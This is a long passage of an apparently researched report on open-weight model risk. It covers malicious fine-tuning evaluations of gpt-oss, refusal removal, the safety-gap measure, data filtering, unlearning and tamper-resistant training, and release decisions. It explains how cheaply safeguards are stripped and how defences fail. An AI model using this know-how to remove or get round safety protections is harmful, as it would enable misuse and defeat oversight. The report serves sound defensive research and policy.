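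Meta's assumption does not justify testing a model with its refusals in place. Someone with no expertise can download a copy that an expert has modified, such as one of the "abliterated" versions of gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues also point out that even an attack on a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A tampering evaluation should therefore assume that the refusals have been removed, whatever the attacker's budget.

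The budget matters more for attackers who want to add abilities. Besides computing power, they need suitable training data and the knowledge to judge whether the training has worked. Wallace and colleagues thought assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. Nobody knows how much of an obstacle this is in practice.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and the concern is mainly about highly motivated attackers. For a harm that only a few well-funded groups would attempt, such as an attack on industrial control systems, testers should assume the attackers have a large budget. For a harm that many people might attempt, such as fraud, results at a small budget are more informative because they indicate how widely the ability would spread.

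### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes. The researchers studied a nearly finished version of the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to learn how it compared with models already available and how much a determined attacker could improve it.

They judged the results against OpenAI's "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had placed its closed model o3 below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so o3 served as the main reference point. The open-weight comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

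The researchers first trained a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused. With a little adjustment, this kind of training could bring refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without lowering scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers then made a separate version for each field.

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to research questions with a web browser, using public and internal biology datasets. It also created laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes for the model to find, because early experiments had shown that the model trailed human experts most at this task. OpenAI's tests covered practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, errors in published protocols, long answers about creating biological threats, and problems with unpublished protocols. For the last test, TroubleshootingBench, specialists with doctorates wrote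 down 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory, and 12 other specialists provided a human baseline. SecureBio ran four more tests.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles that require breaking into a system to find hidden text. They set aside the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. The model could search the web, but not sites with published solutions.

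| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Worse | Clearly better |
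| SecureBio's four tests | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional capture-the-flag | Worse | Not tested |
| Cyber ranges, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not tested |

Training substantially improved the biology scores. Part of the gain came from removing refusals and part from better biological ability. The modified model was generally the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, but it was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training on that task. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help.

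The cyber training made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its scores. Web access also helped very little. The model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, or giving up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking itself.

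The researchers tried several other ways to raise the cyber scores, and none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges through repetition alone would take about 367 attempts at each. A well-funded group searching publicly available code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

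Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open-weight models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier. According to OpenAI's *gpt oss model card*, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the modified model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI had also asked the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

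The researchers gave gpt-oss extra training but did not do the same for the other open-weight models in the comparison, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. With similar training, those models would probably have been more dangerous than their scores suggest. This makes the conclusion about added risk more cautious, because an unmodified model that matched gpt-oss was probably at least as capable, and where gpt-oss scored higher, the extra training might have been the reason.

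Researchers in the study used OpenAI's training methods and a budget that few attackers have, but they could not raise gpt-oss-120b's capabilities clearly above those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI already considered below its danger level. This is good evidence about what the most likely attackers could do in 2025, but weaker evidence about what the same weights might do with better data and tools. The result does not carry over to newer open-weight models, some of which now complete cyber ranges much harder than those on which gpt-oss and o3 scored zero.

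### Measuring the safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in a model's usable dangerous ability with and without its safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, introduced software that estimates this gap. Ideally, the researchers would have asked models realistic dangerous questions and had experts check the answers, but they knew of no such test and thought publishing one could be a serious security risk.

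They instead measured two things separately. For accuracy, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but test knowledge that would be useful for attacks. For compliance, they wrote a set of openly dangerous requests, with 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks, and measured how often a model answered instead of refusing. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of usable dangerous ability:

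usable ability = accuracy × compliance

Suppose a model answers 60% of hazardous questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its usable ability, the share of dangerous requests it would answer correctly, is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, or 3%. If someone removes the safeguards and compliance rises to 95%, usable ability rises to 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, or 57%. The safety gap is the difference, 54 percentage points.

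This calculation assumes that accuracy and compliance are independent, so that the model is as likely to be right about the requests it answers as about those it refuses. That may be false, because a model might answer easy requests and refuse the most technical ones, which it would often have got wrong. If both rates applied to the same set of requests, the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 5% with safeguards, depending on how the two overlap, but only between 55% and 60% without them. The assumption therefore matters less once a model complies with nearly everything.

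A larger uncertainty is that the toolkit measures compliance and accuracy on different questions. A model that picks the right answer from a list may be much worse at explaining a dangerous procedure from start to finish. If only 20% of its answers to real dangerous requests were correct, its usable ability without safeguards would be 19%, not 57%. Multiple choice also rewards guessing. With four options, a model that knows nothing gets about 25% right, so at 95% compliance the formula would give it a usable ability of 24%. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing models than to estimating how dangerous any one of them is.

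Dombrowski and colleagues applied the toolkit to five of Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from around 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while modified versions complied with up to 95%. At 95% compliance, the formula would give the smallest model a usable ability of about 52% and the largest about 81%, compared with less than 5% for most models with safeguards in place, regardless of size. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

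Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy. The original safety training had left the dangerous knowledge in place and only made the models less likely to provide it. The gap therefore widens with size mainly because larger models contain more knowledge, not because their safeguards are easier to remove.

A narrow gap can be misleading for the same reason. If the model in the example had complied with 30% of dangerous requests as released, its gap would have been 39 points instead of 54. It would look better on this measure only because its original safeguards were worse, and someone who removed them would have the same model. Llama-3.3-70B is a real example, as it complied much more often than the others before any modification. For a release decision, the model's ability after modification is more informative than the size of the gap.

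Removing a model's safeguards can leave the quality of its answers almost unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues tried two removal methods. Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models, while the other method had almost no effect. The 405-billion-parameter model was too large for them to use the second method on their equipment, so they fine-tuned a compressed copy instead. Their toolkit removes refusals without adding new skills, so it simulates a less ambitious attacker than OpenAI's study did.

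### How such tests can mislead

A modified model that completes a dangerous task is clearly capable of it, but if the model fails, the testers may not have found the best way to use or modify it. Tampering evaluations are therefore more likely to understate the worst case than to overstate it, provided that the tasks are realistic.

Weak elicitation is one reason a test can understate a model's abilities. In Meta's hacking tests, CWM had only two basic programming tools and 15 minutes for each attempt. It solved 10 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public set of professional-level puzzles, and failed to take over any of 10 practice machines. Meta had found that models rarely succeeded after the time limit, but it acknowledges that the simple tools may have hidden some ability. It also noticed that models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a challenge without attempting it,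 which may have been a lingering effect of safety training.

One of these models, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the hard Cybench challenges, although Wallace and colleagues had reported that it never refused their cyber tasks. Both findings may be true, because a vague answer can lower a score without counting as a refusal. Counting refusals alone will therefore not show whether a model is performing below its ability.

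The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight biology model trained on genetic sequences, left some potentially dangerous data out of its training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that the model's internal activity could still be used to predict how harmful a virus would be, about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data could. Testers who looked only at the model's ordinary output could have missed this.

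Comparisons can also go wrong when testers handle the reference models differently. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a study of how models respond to cyber tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses, compared open-weight models with closed models as their companies offer them. Five of the seven closed models completed none of the risky stages in one set of results, while three open-weight models had the highest threat scores. But 99.5% of the closed models' recorded refusals (5,586 of 5,614) came from the companies' filters and from switches to a substitute model. Those results therefore reflect the closed models' safeguards more than their abilities. For the biology comparison, Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by using a version of o3 that did not refuse.

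Hosting companies can cause the same problem for open-weight models. *CyberDualEval* recorded ten refusals for one such model, MiMo V2.6 Pro, and all of them came from the hosting company's filter. A tester could easily mistake these refusals for the model's own behaviour, but anyone running the weights privately would not encounter them.

If the testing budget is too small, a model can look safe only because the testers stopped early or tried the wrong modification. Casper and colleagues warn that a safeguard may withstand some fine-tuning runs and fail against others that use different data, lengths or settings. Trying every combination would cost too much, and researchers do not yet know which ones they can skip. They also do not agree on how to measure an attacker's effort. Some measure it in fine-tuning steps and others in dollars, which makes their claims hard to compare.

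A large computing budget does not guarantee the right training data. OpenAI's cyber training set contained many cryptography puzzles but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and training on those puzzles hardly improved the model's hacking ability. Z.ai's later gains with GLM-5.3 show that further training can improve it more, although Z.ai probably had far more resources than most attackers.

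Tools also improve after a model's release. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with a browser and a command line, but the researchers noted that earlier studies had gotten better results with more elaborate software that tracks progress and divides work among several agents. A developer's best test on release day may therefore become outdated even though the weights stay the same. Defenders could learn from a repeat test how the risk had changed, but by then the developer could no longer keep the model private.

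Benchmarks can be poor measures of real harm. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless questions about steps that might hold an attacker back. The company's High level concerns what novices can do with a model's help, but the study included no novices. A high score does not show that a beginner could carry out the instructions in a laboratory. A model could also score poorly and still give useful help at a single difficult step. Trials that compare people with and without the model test this risk more directly, but they are slower and can safely measure only the quality of plans or harmless practice work.

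The same problem affects cyber tests. Meta did not test CWM in a full simulation of a company network, where security software and staff might notice an attack, so its results could overstate what the model can do against defended targets. But its tests also measured how well the model works alone, and a model that cannot complete an attack by itself may still save a skilled hacker days of work.

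### Published tests since gpt-oss

Other developers had published little evidence when OpenAI released gpt-oss. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta had not published the methods or results of the CBRN risk tests it said it had run on Llama models. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 contained a short test of how often the model, with its safeguards intact, complied with harmful requests. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1.

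At least one developer has since published the conclusions of a tampering evaluation. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that versions of its Inkling models trained to comply with harmful requests gave no uplift on CBRN or cyber tasks beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company does not publish the scores or its fine-tuning budget, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the testers tried. Meta's CWM report gives detailed scores and settings, but its evaluation included no malicious fine-tuning.

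A full account of a successful modification could help attackers, so developers have a reason to withhold some details. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that secrecy makes it harder for others to check the quality of a test or compare it with another. Casper and colleagues add that without common tests, developers may be tempted to rely on superficial safeguards that look good in their own evaluations. As a compromise, OpenAI described the attacker, the tests, the reference models and the failed attempts, but kept the modified weights and the finer details of the training private.

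## Training protections that survive modification

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, where anyone who downloads the model can recover it. Researchers have therefore looked for protections that leave an attacker less to recover. A developer can keep hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, try to remove the knowledge afterwards, train the model to resist modification, or withhold part of the model from users. All of these can fail against someone with enough data and computing power, so their value depends on how much harder they make misuse.

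### Filtering the pretraining data

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that this knowledge is hard to remove later. Filtering removes documents on a hazardous subject from the collection before training starts.

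O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this works for biology. They targeted facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but tend to go with knowledge of biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data.
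2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and removed those it scored as too likely to be hazardous.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for most of the training they skipped the second stage and removed all the documents the blocklist had caught, 8.4% of the total.

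The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a biology test, and the researchers saw no loss of general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense. To test whether the effect would last, they fine-tuned the models on hazardous-biology text for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with protections added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the main alternative defence, but not the effect of filtering.

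Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared models trained with and without text about CBRN weapons. Filtering out the text reduced accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. Even the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, so this is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model with real expertise. Anthropic also did not test whether fine-tuning could restore what the filter had removed.

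The quality of the filter matters a great deal. Anthropic's researchers compared six ways of spotting harmful documents. The most accurate used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they combined it with a cheaper classifier. The model trained on the filtered data answered slightly more of the hazardous questions correctly than a model trained without any filter. The researchers had measured accuracy on AI-written documents, which they suspect were too different from real ones.

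A filter can also remove a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. It therefore removes about 125 harmless documents for every 98 hazardous ones.

A more precise option is to filter individual words and phrases, since a mostly harmless document may contain a few hazardous sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this on medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because the models were too small to have dangerous abilities. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Compared with a model trained on unfiltered data, it was slightly worse at biology, the nearest subject, and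 no worse at others. A model trained on unfiltered data would need only about 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text equally well, compared with about 1/30 to match a model trained with whole documents filtered out.

Rathi and Radford found that their word-level filter made a model better at learning to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, the filtered model refused these questions twice as often as an unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. This is evidence against the objection that a model may need to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. However, a model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

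Several developers filter their data, but outsiders can rarely judge how well. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, which Fortune (2025) quotes, mentions filtering out "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, which suggests that the method's details matter. Model cards often omit those details, including how much data the developer removed.

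### What it costs to put the knowledge back

A tenfold increase in resistance to fine-tuning may still offer little protection. O'Brien and colleagues ran four of their long fine-tuning attacks in about 17 hours on two H200 processors. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that a single attack costs about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues say that their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, while Maiwald and colleagues interpret 10,000 steps as the most needed to restore the lost knowledge.

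O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is a weak barrier, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect the data to be the main obstacle. Their documents came from a project that spent over $200,000 on datasets and tests, and were only a harmless substitute. An attacker would need hazardous text and the expertise to choose it, but nobody has measured how much harder that is or how good the text would have to be. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of under $100 assumes the attacker already has suitable data.

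Their own experiments show that fine-tuning can undo data filtering when the removed data is available. They studied protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral sequences and the effects of mutations in them, but almost unchanged on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and the computing cost only $47 to $79 even for the largest model.

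### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. This would be much more convenient than filtering because a developer could apply it to a finished model without repeating pretraining. In RMU, a common method, the developer trains the model further so that hazardous text produces random-looking internal activity, while the model's response to other text stays the same. Another method, circuit breaking, redirects the internal activity that harmful text produces.

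These methods can produce strong scores at release that do not last. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the model trained with RMU was initially much worse at medicine than the filtered models, but it recovered almost as soon as fine-tuning began, probably because unlearning changes how a model uses its knowledge without removing much of it.

In a November 2025 update to their report, Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse such techniques. UK AISI similarly says that attackers can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes with dozens of examples.

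Tamper-resistant training aims to keep a model's protections working after someone modifies it. In one approach, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights until the attacks stop working. Casper and colleagues point out that each such training method covers only a narrow range of attacks, so a different attack may succeed. Models that withstand repeated fine-tuning usually lose general knowledge or fluency.

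Measured robustness also depends heavily on who does the testing. Casper and colleagues observe that researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, even the strongest withstand only around several hundred fine-tuning steps.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false information about hazardous biology. This made it slightly slower to learn the real facts, but often raised its score on the biology test. They suspect the false documents made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Combining filtering with circuit breaking worked better, and protected against some attacks that neither method stopped alone.

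### Building protection in during pretraining

Some newer methods go beyond filtering by using the hazardous text during pretraining to make the model worse at the subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) does this with a model trained mainly on filtered data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most strongly medical of the removed documents.

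At about 1 billion parameters, this model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered one, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed with filtering alone. For the smallest model tested, the ratio was three. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and every defence tested failed within the small attack budget. The extra protection was also less clear on medical questions than on medical text. By the end of a longer attack, the model scored at least as well on the questions as one trained with word-level filtering.

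A developer can also try to confine hazardous knowledge to one part of the model and then delete that part. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small share of a model's parameters for biology. Text labelled as biology could change only those parameters, which the researchers set to zero after training. The method tolerates labelling mistakes well, because biology text that the labels miss still tends to change mainly the reserved part. On a small model trained on Wikipedia, attackers needed 92 million tokens to restore the biology, compared with 13 million after RMU. Strict filtering of the training data matched the 92 million figure but left the model with less of its other knowledge. The method made training about 6% less efficient.

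*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to several subjects, with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. One training run produced a model that could replace five separately filtered ones, at a fifth of the cost. A developer could, for example, publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to approved laboratories.

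The separation is incomplete. In a trial with children's stories, Roland and colleagues found that a model with one topic's module removed was still as good at that topic as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. In their tests on real subjects, the attacker had only about half a million tokens for fine-tuning, and the researchers expect larger attacks to recover some of what the modules contained.

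### Partly protected weights

Another approach is to publish most of a model's weights but protect a small part that is important for safety. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a component designed for such a release that stops the rest of the model from learning from harmful examples.

Fine-tuning works by sending a correction signal, called a gradient, backwards through the layers of a model. The component adds a layer near the end of the model that computes

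O(h) = (h W hᵀ) h

where h is the row of numbers that represents the text at that point, hᵀ is the same numbers written as a column, and W is a fixed grid of numbers. Every term in the gradient that passes back through this layer contains either hW or hWᵀ. The researchers choose W so that both products are zero, or nearly zero, for a collection of harmful examples. The gradient then vanishes, and the earlier layers learn nothing from those examples. A second component reverses the layer's effect on the model's output so that the model otherwise works normally. In practice, the layer blocks the gradient whenever a measure based on hW falls below a chosen threshold.

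In six combinations of models and datasets, harmful requests succeeded about as often after fine-tuning on harmful examples as they had before release. On one of the datasets, BeaverTails, the method had more trouble blocking harmful examples without also blocking useful training.

Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker has about 100 harmful examples and one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and uses only ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They exclude attacks that delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected component. They argue that these attacks would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning, and that an attacker who had those resources could build a separate harmful model anyway.

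These exclusions matter because people who run a model on their own computers can normally change any part of it. The defence depends on another measure, such as encryption, to keep the component in place, and the researchers do not claim to have built a finished version. Their assumption about budgets also offers limited reassurance, because one well-resourced person can make a modified copy for many others to use. The results support only the narrower claim that the component can frustrate low-budget fine-tuning while it stays intact.

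A developer can make protections harder to remove by keeping part of the model on its own servers, but users then cannot run the whole model independently, so it is no longer open-weight in the usual sense. The model also runs more slowly, because the two parts have to communicate for every word it produces. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts of small models, and that little is known about large ones. Encrypting the weights so that they work only with the developer's cooperation is possible for models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than today's leading open-weight models.

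### How to read a claim of tamper resistance

A claim that a model is "tamper-resistant" means little unless it includes the attacker's budget, the attacks tried and who tried them. Published results differ in all three, and in their definition of a successful attack.

| Study | Protection | What the attack had to restore | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering | Biology test scores | Resisted up to about 300 million tokens |
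| Rathi and Radford | Word-level filtering | Prediction of medical text | Needed 13 times as many tokens as RMU |
| Shilov and colleagues | Deleting a reserved part | Prediction of biology text | Took 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering plus suppression | Prediction of medical text | Took 2.09 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Filtering viral proteins | Prediction of viral proteins | Took $47 to $79 of computing |
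| Huang and colleagues | Partly protected weights | Compliance with harmful requests | Largely resisted about 100 harmful examples |

The token counts cannot be used to rank the methods, because the models, subjects and tests were different. Even the advantage of filtering over unlearning varied between experiments. It was more than tenfold for O'Brien and colleagues, about sevenfold for Shilov and colleagues, and only 1.5-fold when Rathi and Radford filtered whole documents. A developer that quotes the tenfold figure for its own model should show that its filter, data and model size are similar enough to those of O'Brien and colleagues for the result to apply.

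A buyer or regulator should ask for the budget in money, computing time and data. The number of steps alone can mislead, because one step may use a single example or many. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 passages per step, so their 10,000 steps involved 160,000 passages. Even if a modification needs little computing time, finding the necessary data may be a serious obstacle. A developer that relies on this obstacle should give evidence that the data is hard to find.

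The attacks should include harmless fine-tuning, deliberate tampering and combinations of attacks, since even harmless fine-tuning can remove a fragile protection. O'Brien and colleagues found some defences that worked against fine-tuning and others that worked when the model received hazardous text with the question, but none that withstood both attacks at once.

Except for the protein study, which tested a safeguard already in use, every result in the table comes from researchers testing their own method. That is normal for early research, but a defence can look much weaker when others attack it, as happened with unlearning. For a model that could cause serious harm, a regulator should want results from testers who had the full weights, chose their own attacks and did not stand to gain from the defence succeeding.

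The most important measures of tamper resistance are how quickly an attacker can restore an ability and whether it reaches a dangerous level. Low scores before any attack are not evidence of resistance. In one of Glarou and Jaggi's comparisons, RMU initially damaged a model's medical knowledge more than their own method did, but an attacker could restore it with about a tenth as much text as it took to undo their method.

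### Knowledge supplied at the time of use

A model whose training data excluded a subject can still use information about it given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested their models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the summaries, but this effect did not survive fine-tuning.

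How much this weakens filtering depends on who is using the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if the information is easy to find, people could read it themselves, so the model may add little. But a model could still help a novice by explaining a difficult paper or combining several sources. However, Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their field more effectively than non-experts, and the same may be true of models, so a filtered model might fail to find the right paper or notice an error in it. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

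For a closed model, this weakness can be useful. A company could filter hazardous knowledge out of the weights and give approved users a separate database to consult. An open-weight developer cannot restrict access this way, because anyone can connect a downloaded model to a search engine or a collection of documents.

### Abilities that are hard to separate

Filtering seems to work best for specialised facts that appear in a fairly small share of documents. It is less effective against tendencies that do not depend on precise knowledge, such as producing offensive text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why earlier attempts to filter toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to attack.

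Even when the targeted facts are specialised, the model gets somewhat worse at neighbouring subjects. Anthropic found that an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. For Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, biology questions became harder as well as medical ones, although the effect on biology was about seven times smaller. That may be acceptable for a general assistant but not for one meant for vaccine researchers.

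Separation seems to improve with model size. Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues all found that filtering had a larger effect on bigger models. But the largest model in these three studies had 5 billion parameters, less than 1% of the size of GLM-5.3. Larger models may also learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses.

Hacking is a harder case because finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out how it will behave. Removing guides to writing exploits from the training data might take away some specialist knowledge, but removing everything that teaches these skills would produce a poor programming model. Bengio and colleagues give coding as an example of the conflict between safety and commercial value, and Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive hacking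 from defensive security as an open question.

Roland and colleagues trained a cybersecurity module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted similar text. Removing the module made the model worse at predicting security writing, but this doesn't show whether it also made the model unable to break into a computer.

Hacking ability can also grow during post-training, which filtering the pretraining data does not directly affect. GLM-5.3's gains in exploitation, for example, came from post-training alone. It is also unclear whether developers can remove the ability after training, because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests even after Moonshot had reduced its skill at writing exploits.

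## Deciding whether and in what stages to release the weights

A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. Before publishing, it has to judge how much risk the weights would add beyond what people can already do, and decide how widely to open access in the meantime. A developer that is confident its model adds little risk may publish straight away, while one that is unsure can let people use the model on the developer's own servers while it gathers evidence.

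### Marginal risk

Developers often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is small. Meta did so for Code World Model, and Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models as well as with OpenAI's fixed danger level. The usual form of the argument comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which sets out six steps:

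1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk of this kind exists without open-weight models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Gather evidence of what open-weight models add, compared with the internet, other tools and closed models.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

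Suppose a criminal group wants to attack people who have not yet updated their browsers. Such groups can already study a published security fix, work out which flaw it repairs and write an exploit, but this takes skill and time. Automatic updates are the main defence. The evidence in step four would be how much faster or cheaper the group could work with the new model than with the tools it already has. GLM-5.3 can already produce such an exploit for roughly $1,000, so a later model that does it for $900 would add little, but one that does it for $10 could bring in many more attackers. The developer would then ask browser makers whether they could deliver fixes sooner, and would state what nobody has measured, such as how many criminal groups have everything they need for an attack except the exploit.

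Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to check earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They concluded that there was not enough research at the time to establish the marginal risk of open models. For example, researchers might show that a model explains a dangerous procedure without checking whether a search engine would have given the same answer.

The result depends heavily on which model the developer compares its own with. In August 2026, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that GLM-5.3 had scored 54.4% in Z.ai's own run of ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, but only vetted organisations could use it. Kimi K3, which anyone could download, scored 32.2%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. GLM-5.3 seems to add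 nothing when compared with Mythos 5, but it scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3. The comparison with Kimi K3 is the relevant one for a release decision, because most attackers could not use Mythos 5.

A release also adds less risk if another developer is about to publish an equivalent model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 68 days after Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3. If Moonshot would have published anyway, and the two models are about equally useful to attackers, GLM-5.3 gave attackers its capabilities about ten weeks sooner. Ten weeks matter to an organisation that is still repairing its systems. But this reasoning is easy to abuse, because every developer can justify a release by pointing to a rival that will soon publish, and if they all do this, they will all release their weights.

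### Small additions that add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that a series of small additions can produce a large total, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the current risk of a certain kind of attack. Five developers publish models one after another, and each adds 3%. All five pass. But each addition comes on top of a level that the earlier releases have already raised, so the total increase is

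1.03⁵ − 1 ≈ 0.159

or about 16%, more than three times the limit. Ten such releases would add 34%.

The problem comes from resetting the baseline after each release. If the regulator measured the risk against its level before the first release, it would refuse the second release because that would bring the total to 6.1%.

The total may be lower than 16%, because that figure assumes that each model contributes something new and nothing else changes. Five models that all give the same help add little risk after the first, and better defences can lower the risk between releases. Even so, comparing each new model only with those already released can hide a large change in ability over several releases. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.3 54.4%. A future open-weight model scoring 55% would seem to add almost no risk compared with GLM-5.3, though it would score more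 than 30 points above GLM-5.2.

A moving baseline also lets the least cautious developer set the standard. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, gives an example from 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially posing a high CBRN risk, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The think tank acknowledges that those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's risk measures, so R1 may have been less dangerous in biology. But a developer that wanted to publish a model like Opus 4 could have cited R1 as proof that the release added no risk, without anyone having checked R1 for the same danger.

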